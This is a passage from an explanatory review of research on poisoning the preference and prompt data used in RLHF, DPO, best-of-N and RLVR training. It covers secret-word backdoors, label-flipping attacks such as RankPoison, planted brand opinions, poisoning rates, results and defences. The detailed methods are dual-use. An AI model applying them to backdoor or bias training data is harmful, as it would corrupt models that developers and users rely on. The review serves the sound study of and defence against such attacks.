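The poisoned conversations were also in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the language model had already seen harmful answers after the secret word before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr tested whether this alone could explain the result by training 7B models with supervised fine-tuning only, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. They found no backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. They attribute the attack's generalisation to new prompts and topics to PPO, and say in a footnote that the attack works even if the fine-tuning data is clean.

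Supervised fine-tuning and PPO teach the model different things from the same conversation. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one harmful answer to copy, without showing it that a safe answer would have been worse. The model can reduce its loss by learning something about that particular answer, without learning a general rule about the secret word. In PPO, the model writes its own answers to many triggered prompts, and a reward model that has already generalised from its training pairs scores them all. A rule such as "be harmful when this word appears" improves the score on every triggered prompt, so it is more useful to learn than the details of one answer.

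This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. PPO gives the model more training, not just a different kind. The supervised stage also mixed in clean conversations that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful, so its poisoned share was lower than the stated 5% or 10%. Supervised fine-tuning can plant narrower backdoors. Rando and Tramèr cite an earlier attack that needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a model write negatively or produce nonsense about a chosen subject when a trigger appeared.

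Rando and Tramèr wondered whether training only for harmlessness had affected the result, since a model could earn a good score by refusing everything. They trained another model for both harmlessness and helpfulness, at 3% poisoning, but the backdoor generalised no better.

### Does tolerance of noisy labels explain the resistance?

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and suggest that a method which tolerates honest disagreement between annotators may also withstand deliberate errors.

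Their results make this an unlikely explanation for most of the resistance. Labels enter RLHF when the reward model is trained, and 212 poisoned conversations did serious damage at that stage. The resistance appeared during PPO, which uses no labels. Random disagreement also does little to hide a trigger. In the two-number example, 10% of the honest labels already favour the harmful answer, and the secret word still reverses the score. More honest disagreement would lower the bonus for safety, so the attacker would have less to overcome.

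Noisy labels could still have an indirect effect. They shrink the score gaps, and a smaller gap gives PPO a weaker signal for changing the model's answers. Researchers could test this by adding random errors to the honest labels and checking whether the threshold for a successful backdoor rises. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoning rate, model size, trigger and choice of conversations, but not the amount of noise in the honest labels. For now, the shortage of training on prompts that contain the trigger explains more of what they observed.

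### What the attacker needs from the developer

The attack depends on the developer reusing the reward model's training prompts for PPO, a setup that Rando and Tramèr took from Anthropic's published method. If the developer used new prompts instead, the reward model could still be corrupt, but the secret word would never appear during PPO, so the language model could not learn to respond to it. The risk would return if the developer later used the reward model with prompts that contained the word.

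InstructGPT did not reuse prompts in this way. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* that its reinforcement-learning prompts came only from users, while hired annotators supplied answers and preferences for the earlier stages. A dishonest annotator could have damaged InstructGPT's reward model, but would also have needed to pose as a user to get the secret word into the reinforcement-learning prompts.

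Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. In Anthropic's dataset, the same annotator writes the prompt and ranks the answers, so an attacker in that role can create a poisoned pair alone. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have a second person rank the answers. An honest second annotator would usually mark the safe answer as better, and the pair would then teach the reward model to ignore the secret word. The developer could not simply delete harmful prompts instead, because safety training needs them.

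Rando and Tramèr think it may be impractical for an attacker to supply 5% of the data. On a project the size of InstructGPT, it would take about two dishonest contractors who corrupted everything they labelled. That is hard but conceivable, although the corruption would be much easier to notice than a few bad labels from one person.

The experiment may also misjudge the attacker's chances because the answers in Anthropic's dataset did not come from the models under attack. In a live project, an annotator could see what the developer's model writes and choose prompts that bring out its worst behaviour. But live training could also expose the backdoor sooner. Rando and Tramèr admit that their RLHF process sometimes produced useless text. In their published samples, both sizes of model trained at 10% poisoning answered several harmful requests with only an ellipsis when the secret word was absent.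 Users would object to such answers, even though a reward model for harmlessness may not penalise them.

### Poisoning the prompts alone

Chen and colleagues instead studied an attacker who is an ordinary user and can only send prompts, some of which the developer later uses for PPO. The preference labels and the reward model stay clean.

The attack exploits the fact that the reward model already gives some toxic answers high scores because it fails to detect that they are toxic. The attacker uses freely available models to find prompts that tend to produce such answers, then adds a trigger, which in the main experiment is the name of a political figure. During PPO, the language model writes the toxic answers, is rewarded for them and learns to associate them with the name. In a second version, the attacker also optimises part of the prompt to make the language model more likely to repeat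 a particular toxic sentence. This overcomes the main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, where the attacker had to wait for the language model to write something harmful by chance.

Attackers would need to poison very few prompts. Chen and colleagues consider training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, in which a 1% poisoning rate means 40 to 200 prompts. The average InstructGPT user contributed about 38, so at that rate two to six attackers would be enough, though the paper estimates two to ten.

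On the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, the second version of the attack at 1% poisoning produced an average toxicity score of 0.254 for prompts with the trigger and 0.078 for prompts without it. The original model scored 0.074 with the trigger and 0.079 without it. The gap was smaller at higher poisoning rates, with scores of 0.179 and 0.131 at 5% and 0.217 and 0.139 at 50%. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, and the erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may account for a good part of these results.

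Their tests on GPT-Neo, a family of open models built to resemble GPT-3, included a control in which they added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts. Across three model sizes and two training sets, the optimised attack produced more toxicity on triggered inputs than the control did in four of the six cases. The difference was clearest in the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, which on one training set scored 0.346 for toxicity after the attack and 0.166 after the control. In another test, with the names of two countries and a phone as triggers, the optimised attack made triggered answers between 24% and 89% more toxic than untriggered ones. In the control, the trigger made almost no difference or reduced toxicity.

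The attack probably works on small models, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they write that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" if developers train on users' prompts, whatever reward model they choose. The reward models in the study were mostly small classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, and they concede that the attack depends on how well the reward model detects toxic answers. A reward model that recognised those answers as toxic would give them low scores, and PPO would then train the language model to avoid them.

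Chen and colleagues also found that their models became more vulnerable when PPO ran more rounds of optimisation on each batch of answers. As with Rando and Tramèr's second pass through the prompts, more thorough optimisation carried more of the attacker's behaviour into the language model.

### What happens with newer models

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, repeated the secret-word attack on newer models. They followed Rando and Tramèr's training process with the same Anthropic data, but retuned its settings. Their PPO tests used Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the secret word produced harmful answers to 62.5% of test prompts on Gemma and 62.3% on Llama. At 10%, it did so for about 70% on both.

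This 1% rate isn't directly comparable with the 5% threshold, because Dutta and colleagues poisoned only prompts with violent intent and tested the attack only on such prompts. They found 8,578 violent prompts in the dataset, about a fifth of the total, so poisoning 1% of all the data put the secret word in about 5% of the violent prompts. The attack is closer to Rando and Tramèr's single-topic version than to their universal one, and it gave the language model far more relevant training than poisoning 1% of prompts across all topics would have.

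It is also difficult to tell how many of the harmful answers were due to the secret word. Dutta and colleagues report that, after poisoning at 1%, their models gave harmful answers to 22.7% (Gemma) and 24.1% (Llama) of "normal" inputs. Only 50 of the 200 inputs in that test were violent prompts, and the other 150 were helpful prompts, 50 of them with a trigger. If all the harmful answers came from the violent prompts, the models answered more than 90% of those harmfully without a trigger. The true figure may be far lower, but the published average doesn't rule out a rate that high.

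Another of their tests gives a better comparison. They gave violent prompts, with an angry remark in place of the secret word, to models that had learned the word. Gemma answered 42.0% of these harmfully and Llama 43.7%. If the angry remark itself made little difference, the secret word added about 20 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers at a poisoning rate of 1%. That effect is substantial, and too large to be due to chance in a sample of 200 prompts, but it is much smaller than one might infer from an attack success rate of 62%. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased the difference only slightly, to between 21 and 24 points.

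*GREAT* mainly aimed to replace the secret word with something a user might write naturally. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate thousands of angry remarks, and added a varied selection of 100 to the prompts in the 1% attack. After PPO, the poisoned Gemma and Llama models gave harmful answers to 57.3% and 65.5% of violent prompts that came with angry remarks not used in training. The models had apparently learned to respond to anger in general. *PoisonBench* also found that poisoning can extend to triggers absent from the poisoned data. Strangers can set off a general trigger like anger by accident, which makes it less useful as a password but suits the attacker in *GREAT*, who wants the model to give dangerous advice to angry people who ask about violence.

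A trigger can do things other than unlock forbidden content. According to the summary in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), *RLHFPoison* (2023) introduced the RankPoison attack, which makes a model write much longer answers when triggered. Longer answers should be easier to teach than harmful advice, because a model's answers already vary in length, so a poisoned reward model always has some longer ones to reward.

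These experiments do not show what would happen in a much larger model. The largest language model in any of the PPO studies had 13 billion parameters, and the newer models that Dutta and colleagues trained with PPO were smaller. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models, but that is a narrow range from which to predict how leading commercial models would behave.

Models trained without a separate reward model can also learn to favour an attacker's answers without reliably producing them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a Pythia model trained with DPO gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5% before training. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet when the same models answered new prompts, they usually didn't show the attacker's behaviour.

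## Can poisoned preferences steer a model without a trigger?

A secret word affects only the prompts that contain it. A company that wants an assistant to praise its products to everybody needs the planted behaviour to appear in ordinary answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues tested such an attack, which aims to make a language model mention a chosen company or group, always favourably or always unfavourably, whatever the user asks.

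The researchers picked six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. They tried to plant a positive and a negative view of each in two datasets, which made 24 combinations. The datasets were Stanford Human Preferences and the roughly 44,000 helpfulness pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The attacker could add pairs but could not control how the developer used them.

Google's PaLM 2 wrote the planted answers by revising good answers from the dataset. For example, it revised an answer about preventing wrinkles to mention how long Coca-Cola has been preventing thirst. PaLM 2 also wrote versions with the opposite sentiment. The researchers combined these answers into three kinds of pair.

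| Marked as better | Marked as worse | Lesson for the reward model | Pairs added (Anthropic) | Pairs added (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | Original losing answer | Mention the target | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted answer | Answer with the opposite sentiment | Use the right sentiment | 500 | 750 |
| Original losing answer | Answer with the opposite sentiment | Silence is better than the wrong sentiment | 500 | 750 |

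The added pairs came to 4.6% of the Anthropic data and 1% of the Stanford data. The planted answers were also used in supervised fine-tuning, at rates of 2.3% and 5.1%. The reward model (3 billion parameters) and the language model (11 billion) both belonged to Google's FLAN-T5 family.

### What the reward models learned

On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above human annotators' preferred answer in 95.2% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 80.4% for negative sentiment. For reward models trained on clean data, the figures were 30.5% and 13.9%. The poisoned data compared planted answers only with losing ones, never with preferred ones, so the reward models had generalised beyond the pairs they saw. As with Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, the poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs, which stayed at about 72%.

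On the Stanford dataset, the clean reward models already chose the planted answers in 62.1% and 67.4% of comparisons, possibly because they scored PaLM 2's prose above that of Reddit users. Poisoning raised these rates to a similarly high 91.2% and 88.5%, but it accounts for a much smaller part of the result on this dataset.

The pairs with opposite sentiments were essential for controlling the opinion. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left them out, the reward models chose almost any answer that named the target, including one that insulted a company the attacker wanted to promote. Controlling the opinion also takes more poisoned data than promoting the name. When they halved the number of poisoned pairs in the Anthropic data, the average preference for planted answers fell only from 87.8% to 86.2%, but the reward models usually scored an answer with the wrong sentiment above a good answer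 that didn't mention the target.

The attack also helped the target's rivals. The researchers retested the reward models after replacing each target with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola. On the Anthropic data, the model poisoned in favour of Coca-Cola preferred a favourable answer about Pepsi in 86.4% of comparisons, compared with 97.0% for Coca-Cola. The model had probably learned, in part, to reward friendly mentions of any soft drink.

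### How selection amplifies a rare answer

In each round of best-of-N training, a planted answer had to beat the 31 other answers to the same prompt, which is much harder than beating one.

Suppose that 2% of the model's answers contain the planted content, and that each of these is four times as likely to win as an ordinary answer. Selection then multiplies the odds of planted content by about four. If the retrained model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, the next round multiplies the odds by four again, so after t rounds they are roughly

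4ᵗ × 0.02 / 0.98.

As shares of all answers, this gives 2% at the start, then 8%, 25% and 57%. Negative answers about Antifa on the Anthropic data almost exactly matched this, at 1.9%, 8.5%, 26.6% and 55.7%, but the factor of four was chosen to fit that case. Positive answers about refugees grew faster, from 3.1% to 99.7% in three rounds. Negative answers about Pfizer started and ended at 0.6%, as one would expect if planted answers won no more often than their share of the 32.

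Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers containing the planted content rose over the rounds and reached at least 10% after the third. Eighteen of the 24 combinations met this fairly lenient standard, but the share exceeded half in only 13. All six positive attacks on the Anthropic data reached at least 99.5%. An assistant that praises Shell in response to every question would soon be withdrawn, and the researchers acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive. The attacker can't easily prevent this, because the developer decides how many rounds to run.

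Positive attacks succeeded in 11 of 12 cases and negative ones in seven of 12. On the Anthropic data, negative attacks probably did worse partly because clean reward models gave negative planted answers especially low scores, which the poisoning had to raise further. On the Stanford data, the poisoned reward models favoured both sentiments almost equally, but negative content was rarer before any best-of-N training, appearing in an average of 6.3% of answers, compared with 19.3% for positive content. The negative results are also less certain. When the researchers checked the language model that judged sentiment in the Anthropic runs, it had classified 80% of the negative answers and 93.3% of the positive ones correctly.

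### Two thresholds from one experiment

Baumgärtner and colleagues looked for what separated successful attacks from failed ones. They found that attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred planted answers in at least 82.8% of comparisons. Attacks always succeeded when the planted content appeared in more than 5.3% of the language model's samples before best-of-N training began.

These numbers describe the 24 cases and are not general laws, since testing one more target could have moved either threshold. The 82.8% figure comes from the weakest reward model that led to a success, apart from one at 71.4% that the researchers mention in a footnote. Three attacks failed with reward models above 82.8%. The 5.3% figure is the highest starting share among the failed attacks, and six attacks succeeded from lower shares.

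Two positive attacks show that the thresholds explain little. The attacks for refugees on the Anthropic data and for Coca-Cola on the Stanford data both started with planted content in just over 3% of answers, and their reward models preferred planted answers in 95.4% and 94.0% of comparisons. After three rounds, planted content appeared in 99.7% of answers for one attack and 6.1% for the other. A high score on the reward model test may not carry over to best-of-N, because the test compares PaLM 2's planted answers with answers written for the dataset, whereas best-of-N compares the language model's own drafts with one another.

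It is also unclear what the 5.3% measures. *Best-of-Venom* calls it a share of samples, but elsewhere says the same set of figures counts only the top-ranked answer to each prompt. If the second description is right, the planted content may have been much rarer among the raw samples. Nor can theory be used to judge whether the thresholds would hold elsewhere. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which begins to develop a theory of these attacks, notes that earlier work on them was entirely experimental.

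The thresholds point to an obstacle for an attacker who can poison only the reward model. Like a user who can only vote on answers, this attacker needs the model to write the desired content on its own. *PoisonBench* reports 56 mentions of Tesla in the 160,800 preferred answers of its HH-RLHF training set, or about 0.03%. If each round quadrupled the odds of a mention, three rounds would raise that share to only about 2%. A reward model with a stronger bias could raise it further, but Baumgärtner and colleagues started from a much higher share because they had planted answers in the supervised fine-tuning data.

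### Do separate data sources stop the attack?

Because the attack depends on both stages, a developer could defend against it by taking the reward model's training data and the fine-tuning data from different sources. An attacker who corrupts one source would then poison only one stage.

Baumgärtner and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they had a clean reward model re-rank answers that the fully poisoned language models had already written. In the early rounds, it selected few of the planted answers that the poisoned reward model had favoured. It selected them often only when most of the available answers mentioned the target.

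The test is encouraging but incomplete. The researchers never trained the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so they could not see whether the planted content would fade or slowly grow over several rounds. They also didn't simulate the opposite case, a poisoned reward model with clean fine-tuning data. A clean reward model does not always penalize planted content, as the Stanford results had already shown.

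In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 with poison in only one stage, although their attack used a trigger phrase that unlocked harmful answers. In supervised fine-tuning, poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, or about 90 examples in a set of 24,500, raised the attack success rate above 90%. PPO with a clean reward model then reduced the rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs and leaving the fine-tuning data clean also achieved almost nothing. Poisoning both stages with the same trigger worked on the larger models but not on the smallest (1.7 billion parameters).

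This is better evidence for separation than the original simulation, but no single attacker must be able to reach both sources. Someone who contributes to two public datasets can poison both stages. Two independent attackers were much less dangerous in this test. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect after PPO and the preference trigger had almost none.

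Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO with a poisoned reward model could not restore the backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning if they ran a round of clean DPO in between. This suggests that clean training does more than deactivate the backdoor, although they describe it as only doing that.

The newer study found that poisoning the reward model alone fails, which conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's report that their attack worked even with clean fine-tuning data. The 4,500 refusal examples in the newer study's fine-tuning set may have made harmful answers too rare for PPO to reinforce. Nobody has yet repeated the separation test by retraining a model against an attack without a trigger, the case the defence was meant for.

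### RankPoison: choosing which labels to flip

The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* writes new answers, but a malicious annotator who can only rank existing answers has to find pairs where the wrong label trains the model toward the behavior they want. RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison*, selects such pairs to make a model's answers longer, which costs users more because commercial providers usually charge by the token.

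The attacker starts with pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one, since flipping their labels rewards length. A clean reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the attacker discards pairs whose scores differ widely. This avoids flipping pairs in which one answer is clearly safer, so the attack does less damage to the reward model's judgement of safety. The attacker then flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

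The researchers tested RankPoison on LLaMA-7B with PPO, using the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs. They compared it with a simpler attack that also flipped 5% of the labels but chose them at random from pairs whose preferred answer was the shorter one.

| | Clean labels | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
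| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Answers classed as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer, although the poisoned reward model had no overall preference for length. The clean reward model tended to favour shorter answers, and the flipped preference labels removed that tendency. An attacker can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially by cancelling an existing preference, without creating the opposite one.

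The attack raised the share of harmful answers by a third, so *RLHFPoison* somewhat overstates its result when it claims that safety is left intact. However, a clean reward model scored the poisoned model's answers slightly higher on average than the clean model's. Choosing pairs with similar scores clearly helped. Without that step, answers grew to 116 tokens and 16.7% of them were harmful. The method also works for other habits of style. Flipping labels to favour exclamation marks raised the share of answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%.

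A dishonest annotator could not easily carry out this attack. RankPoison assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset and pick the most useful 5% of labels to flip, about 16,500 in this case. An annotator who labels 5% of the pairs would have to flip all of them and could not pick the most useful ones. The operator of a training platform would have the necessary access. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that searches a customer's preference data for a chosen topic and flips some or all of the matching labels. *SAFER* (2025) selects data by a more refined method than comparing lengths. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to choose which preference data to alter.

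The researchers also tried a version of RankPoison with a trigger. Their annotator cannot edit prompts, so the trigger had to be already common in the data, and they chose questions that begin with "How". The attack lengthened answers to these questions by 24%, but also lengthened answers to all other prompts by 14%. The share of harmful answers to those other prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. This trigger therefore gave the attacker much less control than a secret word would have.

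Like *Best-of-Venom*, *RLHFPoison* found that more optimisation against the poisoned reward model strengthened the attack. But the most thoroughly poisoned reward model did not do the most harm. The reward model trained for a single pass favoured long answers more than those trained for two or three, yet it led to the shortest answers after PPO. This is another reason to be wary of predicting an attack's success from tests of the reward model alone.

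### How far later work agrees

Later experiments confirm that preference data can plant a name or an opinion, but nearly all of them use a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tried to plant a negative opinion about AI, which the model was supposed to express whenever the subject came up. The attack had limited success, which fits the earlier finding that negative opinions are hard to plant, though the paper did not test a positive opinion for comparison.

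*PoisonBench*, whose final version covers 22 models, is closer to the original attack. Its researchers poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs so that a model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a short, common question followed the user's request. They left the supervised fine-tuning data clean and trained with DPO, so the model did not first have to write the planted answers itself.

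Averaged over the four targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. In Llama-3-8B, it added 86 points for Trump and only six for Tesla. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost as if their data had been clean, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks meant to reach every user. But it confirms that success depends heavily on the target, and it shows that the choice of model matters at least as much. Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked only one language model, so their 18 successes out of 24 don't reliably indicate how often the attack would work on another.

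## What changes when no reward model is learned?

A poisoned reward model can only reward answers that the language model already writes, so several of the attacks on PPO and best-of-N failed. DPO and RLVR don't use a learned reward model. This helps the attacker in DPO, which trains the language model directly on the text in the preference pairs, so the model doesn't have to produce the attacker's answer first. RLVR limits the attacker because it has no preference labels to poison. The attacker has to tamper with the prompts, the answer checker or, in some systems, the answers.

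### How a flipped label acts in DPO

The DPO loss comes from the ideal solution to the RLHF trade-off, which multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a pair with winner w and loser l:

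−log σ( β · log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] ).

Each logarithm measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and β converts this into points of reward. If β is 0.1, an answer that becomes 20 times more probable gains 0.3 points. The loss falls when the winner gains more points than the loser.

For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the winner's text and lowers that of the loser's. The strength of this update is proportional to σ(loser's points − winner's points). At the start of training, both answers have equal points, so the factor is 0.5 for every pair, honest or forged. If the model later learns to put the safe answer two points ahead, the factor becomes 0.12 for an honest label and 0.88 for a flipped one. Labels that contradict a reward model also produce larger updates, but in DPO the update changes the language model itself. If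 the flipped label marks a harmful answer as the winner, training makes the language model more likely to write that answer.

In theory, DPO and PPO arrive at the same policy, so the triggered labels in the earlier example would make the model favour the harmful answer by the same margin under either method, although PPO may never reach that policy in practice.

### Which attacks work at 0.5%

Researchers often cite *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that poisoning only 0.5% of the data is enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO. The team poisoned the same Anthropic data in the same way as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5% is again about 212 pairs.

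The attacker in this experiment needs access to the full dataset and to the model that the developer will train. They first train that model with DPO on the clean data, then calculate how many points higher the preferred answer scores than the other in each pair. They poison the pairs with the largest gaps, where a flipped label contradicts honest training most strongly.

The table compares this selection with random choice after five passes through the data. A clean reward model scored the answers to 200 test prompts, and each figure shows how much more harmful the answers were with the trigger than without it.

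| Poisoning rate | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 7B, selected | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, selected | Gemma 7B, random | Gemma 7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of the data did almost nothing. Poisoning a selected 0.5% had a clear effect, but on Mistral and Gemma it was only about half as large as the effect of poisoning a random 4%. The claim that these two attacks are equivalent fits Llama 2 best. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of that model's triggered answers from 1 to 5, and after five passes the averages were 3.42 for the selected 0.5% and 3.43 for the random 4%. After two passes, the selected 0.5% averaged only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for a random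 0.5%. These averages don't measure how many of the answers were harmful.

An attacker who doesn't know the target model would struggle to select the most useful pairs. The most useful 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with either. A dishonest annotator, who sees only their own share of the pairs, is closer to an attacker who picks pairs at random and would need to poison about 4% or 5% of them.

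Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A quarter of this dataset is more than 10,000 pairs, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical to poison.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

The 2024 paper by Pathmanathan and colleagues offers mixed evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, though Sanderson and colleagues cite it as establishing this. Its figures of 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO aren't directly comparable, because the poisoned pairs were selected for DPO but random for PPO. When the researchers poisoned a random 10% of the data for both methods, the results were similar. But that test couldn't have shown a difference at lower rates, because 10% was already enough for Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO.

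Choosing which pairs to poison seems to help more against DPO than against RLHF, since Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attacker gained no consistent advantage over RLHF from choosing pairs in a similar way. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages weaken the effect of selection, but they did not test this explanation.

Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments provide better evidence that DPO is more exposed. The team flipped randomly chosen triggered pairs and left the supervised fine-tuning data clean. With DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, a poisoning rate of 1.5% produced harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered test prompts, and a rate of 2% produced them for every prompt. Their PPO attack had almost no effect on the same model even at 5%, which fits the idea that DPO helps the attacker by supplying a ready-made harmful answer.

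The DPO attack needed less poison when some of it went into the supervised fine-tuning data. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs raised the success rate to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as the same total amount of poison as 1.5% of the pairs, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the preference set had its full 42,500 or so pairs, the attack on both datasets used about 450 poisoned examples, and the attack on the preference pairs alone used about 640. When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, clean DPO reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, as clean PPO did.

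### How a model can prefer an answer and seldom write it

The DPO test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* had a much weaker result at a higher poisoning rate. In a BenchDoor attack, the poisoned data also improves a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. The researchers took public, supervised fine-tuned versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained them with DPO for one pass on Anthropic preference pairs. In the poisoned 10% of pairs, the prompt was about AI, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view.

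Both models learned to favour the negative answer in almost every poisoned pair. On new prompts, however, Pythia expressed the negative view only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, up from 1% for each. There was a real incentive to train Qwen on the data, because its helpfulness score rose from 58.2 to 76.5, while Pythia's rose by one point.

The researchers suggest that the cause may be DPO's loss, which depends only on the probability of one answer relative to the other. Suppose that training reduces a model's chance of writing the negative answer from one in a billion to one in two billion, and its chance of writing the neutral answer from one in ten million to one in 200 billion. The negative answer was 100 times less likely than the neutral one and is now 100 times more likely. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.34, even though the model now writes the negative answer half as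 often. The probability taken from the neutral answer has gone to other texts, most of which may contain no opinion about AI.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because its loss is −log π(answer), which falls only when the answer itself becomes more probable. The paper's main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. But those experiments used different tasks and mostly smaller models, so the loss may not be the only reason for the gap.

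The two DPO measurements also used different data. The researchers compared probabilities on the training pairs but counted written opinions on new prompts, so the models may have memorised which text in each training pair to favour. Comparing probabilities on new pairs would have helped separate poor generalisation from the effect of the loss. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain part of the difference between 30% and 7%.

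DPO can teach a model to write what an attacker wants, as it did with the planted names in some of the *PoisonBench* models. Naming a company may be easier to learn than volunteering an opinion. A developer checking for poisoning should therefore read the model's own answers, because its preferences between prepared answers can be very different from what it writes.

### Does a program-set reward leave anything to poison?

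The reward in RLVR is often 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Many developers combine RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

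Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO with such rewards is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could flip. This rules out every label-flipping attack described so far. But the argument doesn't cover the prompts, which developers may still take from public datasets, and it doesn't show that correct answers are safe.

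### Poisoned prompts with honest rewards

*Backdoors in RLVR* exploits that second gap. The attacker adds prompts to the training set but cannot change the checker, the reward or the model's answers. Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with a problem that the checker can mark. A long set of instructions, which also serves as the trigger, arranges the task so that a model that refuses stops before solving the problem and gets no reward. An answer that complies with the harmful request and then solves the problem gets the full reward, because the checker correctly accepts the solution.

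The general theory of RLHF explains why this works. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of errors in RLVR, points out that the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model. This gives harmful text no advantage on an ordinary mathematics problem, but nearly all accepted answers to a poisoned prompt contain it. If the model initially complies 5% of the time and always solves the problem when it does, a reward of 1 with β at 0.2 would raise compliance to about 89%.

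The model still has to comply occasionally on its own, as in PPO. The researchers improved the odds by testing candidate prompts on a set of open Llama 3 models. They kept prompts that sometimes produced an answer both harmful and correct, and favoured those with the most mixed results, which give GRPO the most to learn from. Skipping the first step cut the attack's success on one set of harmful requests from 59.0% to 9.3%, and skipping the second cut it to 42.6%. Each poisoned prompt also had 40 chances to work, with eight answers in each of five passes, so 200 prompts produced 8,000 answers. The 5% attack on PPO had only about 2,130 triggered prompts, each seen once.

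The main tests covered five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The researchers trained each on mathematics (8,000 examples), science (13,000) or programming (10,000), adding 200 poisoned prompts each time. The poisoning rates were therefore about 2.4%, 1.5% and 2.0%, although the abstract gives the rate as less than 2%. The attack worked about equally well when they changed the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts constant.

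| Model | Trigger, clean training | Trigger, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.0–13.5% | 71.6–74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2–15.6% | 61.9–67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.8–11.2% | 60.5–64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7–25.8% | 67.1–73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7–11.5% | 72.9–76.3% |

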